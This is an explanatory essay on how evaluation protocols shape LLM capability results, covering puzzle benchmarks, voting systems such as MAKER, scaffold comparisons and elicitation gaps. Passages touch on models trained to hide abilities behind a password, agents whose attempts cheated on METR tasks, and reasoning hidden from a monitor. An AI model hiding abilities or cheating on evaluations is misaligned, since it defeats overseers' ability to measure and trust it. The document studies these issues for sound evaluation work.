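All four models tested got perfect scores with Python, including two without a thinking mode. A correct program works for any number of disks, so the score no longer depends on the length of the solution. The scratchpad did not clearly help. Its limit of five responses can't explain the failures at 9 disks, because a list of 511 moves fits easily into one response.

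The results for the other puzzles are less trustworthy. DeepSeek-R1 with Python supposedly solved four out of five River Crossing puzzles at 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs, although Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, which make these puzzles impossible. In Checkers Jumping, every model failed every time, even with Python and only three checkers per side. A board that size has 140 possible arrangements, which a short search program can check almost instantly. Both results suggest a fault in the prompts or the checking program.

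Models may also fail because they lose track of where the disks are. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to track them by using an interactive environment. The model made one move per tool call, and the environment blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without a chain of thought, failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole list of moves at once. They often got stuck in loops. With 8 disks, about 40% of returns to an earlier position were followed by a continuation the model had already tried.

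Su and colleagues suggest that writing the list in one response lets a model recite a memorized solution, while the interactive version makes it choose each move. This is plausible, but they ran each condition only once and did not test reasoning models in the environment. The prompt also contained no rule for choosing moves, and feedback on the position evidently didn't make up for the lack of one.

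### A million steps with voting

MAKER, a system from Cognizant AI Lab, also asks for one move per call, but it solved the puzzle with 20 disks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built it around GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a trained chain of thought. For each move, the system works as follows:

1. The program sends the model the current position, the previous move and the rule about the smallest disk.
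2. The model writes the next move and the resulting position.
3. The program discards the response if it is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
4. The program repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. The winning move and position go into the next prompt, and the program drops everything else.

The system got all 1,048,575 moves right. Su and colleagues had also used one call per move, but they included the full history in every prompt and didn't use the rule or the vote.

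The arithmetic of the vote explains how an unreliable model can be part of such a reliable system. Suppose each response is right with probability p, and all the wrong responses give the same rival answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and swap every vote. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

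P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

For s independent steps, the chance of a perfect run is this number to the power of s. With p = 99%, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer:

| Required lead | Wrong decisions | Chance of 1,048,575 correct steps | Calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | Nearly 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Nearly 0 | 2.0 |
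| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Increasing the lead from three to four raises the chance of success from 34% to 99% and takes about a third more calls. A lead of three was enough for GPT-4.1-mini because its error rate was well below 1%. In theory, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting on whole solutions would be impractical. At 99% accuracy per move, only about one in 29,000 complete move lists for 10 disks would be correct, and the tester would need several that agree. Voting on each move until one answer leads by three votes would take about 3,100 short calls.

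The calculation assumes that errors are independent. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, some steps were harder than others. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes because the model sometimes mistook the first number in a peg's list, which is the bottom disk, for the top one.

Discarding long or badly formatted responses helped with such steps. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. When the program instead repaired badly formatted responses and allowed long ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than would be expected if errors were independent.

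The designers made most of the decisions a solver would normally make. They supplied the rule, defined a step, and chose what information to pass on. They set the required lead after measuring error rates on steps whose answers they already knew. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tests execution, not the discovery of a strategy. They also describe the puzzle as one that no single-agent system could solve. This is fair for a model that must write out a million moves, but a model allowed to write a program needs only one call.

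### Steps that voting can't fix

Like voting on whole answers, step-level voting fails where a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single rival has 60%, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it 1.7% of the time. One such step can make a run fail even if the model gets every other step right.

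Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, this time with a complete strategy in the prompt. With n checkers per side, the puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 13 per side takes only 195 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini, at low reasoning effort, was nearly always right on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers per side it was wrong more than half the time on a few. In the Tower of Hanoi, its error rate stayed at or below 8% on every step with up to 12 disks, which explains why voting works so well there.

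In most Checkers Jumping errors, the models chose a valid move but then lost or added a checker while copying a long row of identical letters. In the Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, so a missing one is easier to notice. When calls are isolated, a copying error is permanent because the next call receives only the damaged board and has no earlier position to compare it with. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

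LEAD gives the model more context when a step looks difficult. The program first collects several independent predictions of the next move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves in a row, starting from both the current position and the one before it. The program discards predictions that contradict the moves already made, then settles the disputed step by a vote among the rest.

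A step can be harder when it comes first in a response than when it comes a few moves later. With 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there and 100% of the time when it started two moves earlier. Using o4-mini, LEAD solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers per side, while solving each step in isolation stopped working beyond 11. LEAD used about 7 million tokens per puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for voting on isolated steps.

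A simpler repair might also work. MAKER's format check rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A similar check could count the checkers and reject boards with a missing or extra one, and the remaining votes would be more likely to favour the right answer. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, but they tested neither idea.

### What counts as solving the puzzle

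The Tower of Hanoi results look contradictory only if they all measure the same ability. Each protocol leaves a different part of the work to the model:

| What the tester asks for | Result | What success requires of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Every move in one response | Collapse at around 8 disks | Long, exact execution |
| A program that produces the moves | Success at 13 and 15 disks | Knowing the algorithm and coding it correctly |
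| One move per call, with feedback but no rule | Collapse at even fewer disks | Planning, and noticing loops |
| One move per call, with a rule and voting | Success at 20 disks | Usually applying a simple rule correctly |

In the last row, the score mainly measures the reliability of the whole system, including its designers' choices. The exact sizes also depend on the models. The newest model in these studies is GPT-5.2, so the collapse at 8 disks does not show where the leading models of late 2026 would fail.

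The Tower of Hanoi test also raises the question of whether using code is a fair way to pass. Lawrence Chan of METR, quoted in The Decoder, would judge the model together with the tools that ordinary chat products already give it. He thinks the models show good judgement in writing shorter chains of thought on large puzzles, because listing thousands of moves by hand is a poor way to solve them. Shojaee and colleagues want to know what the model can work out in text, without such tools.

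They also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. DeepSeek-R1 could write at least this simple program without being able to list the moves reliably. At 9 disks, it failed all five times when it had to list the moves and succeeded all five times when it could write the program.

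## Choosing a protocol for a given claim

DeepSeek-R1's two results on the 9-disk Tower of Hanoi are both valid, but they support different claims. The table matches four common claims with protocols that can support them.

| Claim | Protocol | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model can work this out without written steps | Answer-only condition, with compliance checked | The model writes steps anyway |
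| Model A is better than model B | The same tasks and budget for both, in more than one scaffold | The scaffold suits one model better |
| The product will do this for its users | The product itself, on tasks like those of its users | The benchmark tasks are different |
| The model can't do this dangerous thing | The strongest protocol the tester can manage | Someone finds a better one |

### Working without written steps

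Only the answer-only condition can show what a model computes without written steps. The tester has to report how often the model gives just the answer, since some models, such as Qwen3-4B, write out their working anyway. The problems also have to be new, so that the model can't recite memorized answers.

Answer-only prompting can also understate what a model can do. Repeating the problem in the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.5's answer-only score by 6 points. A developer who wants to know how much reasoning a model could do without a monitor seeing it should try several prompt variants like this one and report the best score.

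### Which of two models is better

When two models are each tested in their own developer's scaffold, a difference in their scores on agent tasks could come from the models or from the scaffolds. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, therefore argue that anyone comparing models should hold everything around them fixed, including the general instructions, the format of the record, the way the model calls tools and the environment it works in. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools, and companies could still build their products however they like.

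Small details of a scaffold can decide whether a model passes a task. If a tool call contains a stray comma, a strict parser counts it as a failure, while a lenient one repairs it. The environment can change too. BrowseComp, a test of web research, has models search the live web, and a later study found that many of its answers had changed or disappeared.

Zhu and colleagues respond to six objections to a standard scaffold. They think it wouldn't slow innovation, because it would apply only to comparisons between models. They reject testing every model in a finished product such as Claude Code, because its developer tuned it for its own models. They think ordinary question-and-answer tests are insufficient, because these can't measure how a model recovers from a failed step. In their view, existing projects and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools, cover only part of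 the problem. They concede that a fixed environment is less realistic, but compare it to a written exam and say that a candidate who fails one is unlikely to succeed in practice.

Their objection to Claude Code partly applies to smolagents, the open-source scaffold they recommend as the reference. Even a scaffold that no company tuned for its own model can suit some models better than others. Testing every model in the same scaffold, like giving them all the same prompt, cancels the scaffold's general effect on scores but not the advantage it gives to the models it suits. The exam analogy is also too optimistic, since a model that fails in one scaffold often succeeds in another.

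The alternative is to give each model the scaffold that suits it best. In February, METR (2026) tested whether developers' own scaffolds beat its usual general ones. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions and carries out the highest-rated one. When METR repeatedly resampled the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither product had a detectable advantage.

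This supports using general scaffolds, but not necessarily the same one for every model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. METR's tasks also run without a user, whereas developers built Claude Code and Codex mainly for interactive work. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering further help, as if a user were present. The measurements are also imprecise. METR (2026) put Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so the test could have missed a moderate difference between scaffolds.

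### Do rankings hold better than scores?

If changing the scaffold shifted every model's score by about the same amount, it wouldn't affect which model came first. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used results from eight agent benchmarks to test whether an agent's performance on some of the tasks predicts its performance on all of them, and found that rankings are easier to predict than scores. The table gives R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction of the scores, and the rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect prediction of the order.

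| Agents whose results were predicted | R² for scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent left out at a time | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| All agents with one scaffold left out | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.54 | 0.90 |

These figures come from the task-selection method that worked best on each benchmark. Averaged over all methods, rank correlations were 0.86 to 0.91 and R² values were 0.46 to 0.74, so both predictions are weaker but the contrast remains.

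Each agent in the data is a model together with its scaffold, so the result doesn't show that models keep their order when the scaffold changes. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured this directly by comparing rankings of the same models on the same tasks under different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a set of web tasks. The second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58. Ndzomga's rank correlation on Online Mind2Web stayed above 0.90 with an unfamiliar scaffold. These results are compatible, because a subset of the tasks may rank the agents correctly even when a new scaffold changes the models' order.

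Small tests can't settle whether model rankings depend on the scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with one Claude model in one scaffold, tied with a different Claude model in a second, and came last in a third. But the test had only 15 tasks, and rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same setup changed its score by two tasks.

A tester who wants to claim that one model is better in general should therefore run both models in several scaffolds and report each result. This is expensive, since running one agent once through the benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard costs roughly $800 by Ndzomga's count. Ndzomga proposes using only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and mostly preserves the ranking. The savings could pay for a second scaffold. Ndzomga advises against this shortcut for claims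 about absolute capability, and it would be particularly bad for a danger test because it discards the hardest tasks.

Testing each model in its best scaffold supports a claim about how well each model can perform after some tuning. The comparison is fair only if both models get the same tuning effort and the final score comes from new tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of development tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set. If one model wins in a shared scaffold and the other wins when each uses its best scaffold, the tester should report both results and not claim that either model is better overall.

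### What a deployed product will do

A company choosing a model for a product needs to test the model inside that product, with its tools, instructions and spending limits. The score will not separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, but the company will deploy them together.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) shows how a benchmark designed for research can mislead developers. NovelQA gives a model the text of a novel, then asks all its questions about the novel at once. Under this protocol, retrieving only the relevant passages for each question was about as accurate as processing the whole novel and cost half as much. But real users usually ask one question at a time, so a system without retrieval has to process the whole novel again for each one. Under those conditions, retrieval cost less than a twentieth as much. A developer relying on the benchmark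 would underestimate retrieval's cost advantage about tenfold.

Even a realistic benchmark can overstate how well a product will work. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR notes that agents rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks. Agents that solved hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR also points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a 50% time horizon of four hours doesn't mean that a company can delegate four-hour tasks.

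Agent benchmarks can also understate how useful a product is, because most of them leave out the user. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. A product whose users check and correct its work could be useful even if its model fails the same tasks alone.

### That a model can't do something dangerous

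A claim that a model can't do something dangerous covers every protocol that a user or attacker might try. One success refutes the claim, but a failure may only mean that the tester used a poor protocol.

The elicitation gap can be large. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. It solved about 33% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% for the best public scaffold known to use the same model. Pimpale and colleagues explain that the best scaffolds usually give models more tools or computation, and often include prompts written for the benchmark, such as separate instructions for locating the bug and writing tests.

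Even if the best scaffold solved every task that the simple one did, the simple scaffold missed

(62.2 − 33) / 62.2 ≈ 47%

of the tasks that the best one solved. This figure helps to show how little a failure proves. Let c be the probability, before the test, that the model has the dangerous capability, and let m be the chance that the protocol misses it. If a model without the capability always fails, then after a failure

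P(capable | failure) = cm / (cm + 1 − c)

The table starts from c = 50%. Its first row uses GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the memory errors in a security benchmark and eventually exploited all of them.

| Protocol | Chance of missing the capability | Probability of the capability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's first scaffold | 95% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's simple scaffold | At least 47% | At least 32% |
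| A thorough protocol (invented) | 5% | 5% |

When a model fails a dangerous task in a weak scaffold, the failure hardly changes the probability that the model can do the task. The same is true of failing a single-shot test when the task requires tools, many steps or repeated attempts. Running the weak protocol on more tasks doesn't solve the problem, because a missing tool or a short token limit can cause every failure.

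*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates an even larger gap, reducing a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps, such as removing tools and reasoning. Only three of the steps come from measured comparisons on the benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model, so the total drop isn't a measured elicitation gap for one model.

The strongest practical protocol includes long chains of thought, suitable tools, a tuned scaffold and many attempts. It may also include fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested how well training uncovers abilities that prompts don't. The researchers trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, so they could check each technique against an ability they knew was there. Fine-tuning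 on a few good demonstrations often recovered the ability without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a narrower field. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to judge the model's answers, also often worked but was less reliable. However, a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to recover than one a model fails to show for ordinary reasons.

Fine-tuning matters most if attackers could train the model themselves, as they can when the developer publishes its weights. If attackers can reach the model only through the developer's interface, the tester can skip techniques the interface doesn't allow, but the claim then depends on nobody stealing the weights.

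### How METR sets an upper limit

A time horizon is a lower bound on what a model can do on the benchmark's tasks, because a better scaffold might produce a longer one. But METR treats its benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what agents can do on real-world tasks, where they usually do worse.

METR's argument therefore requires that the benchmark result itself isn't far too low. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and looked for reasons why the true figure might be much higher:

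| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Count attempts that cheated as successes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Leave out seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Use OpenAI's Codex scaffold | Under 1 hour |
| Allow up to 32 million tokens per attempt | Modest gains beyond 5 million |

The Codex run used a somewhat different set of tasks, so its result is only roughly comparable. Leaving out faulty tasks can also make a model look too good, because METR searched for faults only among the failures. METR warns of the same error in its evaluation guide.

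METR also asked OpenAI whether anyone had suppressed the model's abilities, and whether OpenAI had shared every technique known to drastically improve the model's performance. OpenAI gave assurances on both points, but METR did not verify them. Outside testers often have to rely on such assurances, because the developer knows best how to get the most out of its model. But the developer also has an interest in a reassuring result.

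METR then extrapolated past progress to estimate how capable OpenAI's models could become within six months, and concluded that the risk would still be low. METR's resources for evaluators also mention a "safety margin" to allow for further post-training enhancements to an agent.

Establishing an upper limit on a model's capability also requires tasks that the model fails. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so a model that solves nearly all of them could be capable of much more.

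### Credit for the designers' work

A model's score under a strong protocol can reflect knowledge and computation that the protocol's designers supplied, such as MAKER's rule for every move in the Tower of Hanoi. The main checks for this are retry baselines, equal budgets, held-out tasks and ablations.

A retry baseline runs a simple method several times. Suppose one attempt solves 40% of tasks, and an elaborate agent solves 80% at five times the price. If the attempts are independent and a perfect checker recognises a correct answer, five attempts solve

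1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

The simple method wins, and because it stops at the first success, it needs only 2.3 attempts on average. The agent's design may add nothing beyond extra computation. The conclusion depends on both assumptions, though:

| Conditions for the simple method | Solved within five attempts |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, perfect checker | 92% |
| Independent attempts, checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | 83% |
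| Independent attempts, checker accepts 20% of wrong answers | 75% |
| Perfect checker, but half the tasks are never solved and the rest 80% of the time | 50% |

In the last two cases the agent is better, and without any checker the simple method stays at 40%.

Kapoor and colleagues tested three published agents, Reflexion, LDB and LATS, on HumanEval, whose programming problems come with example tests. They compared the agents with a baseline that retries up to five times and gradually raises the temperature. The best agent was not significantly more accurate than the baseline. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than the baseline, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that planning and reflection may still help on harder tasks.

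Comparing results at equal budgets requires a unit for the budget. Dollars are useful to a buyer, but prices change, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting token counts as well. A tester can also raise the budget until the score stops improving. When METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, the model's time horizon barely changed, so the smaller budget probably hadn't limited its performance.

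Held-out tasks can show whether an agent's score depends on knowledge of the test itself. On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, an agent called STeP had the top score of 35.8%, over 10 points above the next agent. Its developers had written procedures for specific tasks, such as adding a fixed ending to a web address to reach a user's profile, which would fail on unfamiliar sites. Kapoor and colleagues examined 33 agent benchmarks and found that 17 had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. Held-out tasks must also differ enough from the others to reveal this kind of knowledge. MAKER's rule works for any number of disks, so revealing its role would take a new puzzle rather than a different number of disks.

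An ablation removes one part of the system and measures the change, so it can miss the importance of parts that can substitute for each other. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 could do without either one of the editing tools and the command line, but this doesn't mean it could do without both.

Separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's matters less for a claim that a model is dangerous, because attackers can use other people's scaffolds too. It still matters if the scaffold itself contains the dangerous knowledge. Running a much weaker model in the same scaffold would help show how much the tested model contributes.

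### What to report

Readers can match a score to a claim only if they know the protocol, and most papers leave much of it out. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to audit 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They could analyse the full text of 4,766. Where the setting applied, 71.9% of these papers described the prompting strategy, 21.2% the reasoning mode and 5.6% the use of tools. Only 1.18% reported every applicable setting, though this rose to 3% among papers from 2026, and 18.4% gave the date of the test. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

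Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist. A shorter list covers the choices that most often change how a reader should interpret a score:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the score describes a model, a product or a limit on capability |
| Model | Exact version, means of access and test dates |
| Prompt | Full text, worked examples and number of wordings tried |
| Reasoning | Mode, effort, token limit and share of responses cut off |
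| Scaffold | Version, tools, network access and any changes |
| Attempts | Number per task, and how one answer was chosen |
| Feedback | Whether the model, a program or the reference answer judged each attempt |
| Scoring | Grading rule, and treatment of refusals and unreadable answers |
| Tuning | Which tasks the tester used to adjust the protocol |
| Cost and uncertainty | Tokens, price, number of runs and what the error bars include |

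Ndzomga also asks benchmark operators to publish a single file with one row for each agent and task, giving the outcome, model, scaffold and date, so that other researchers can compare two models on the same tasks or recalculate scores after removing a faulty task.
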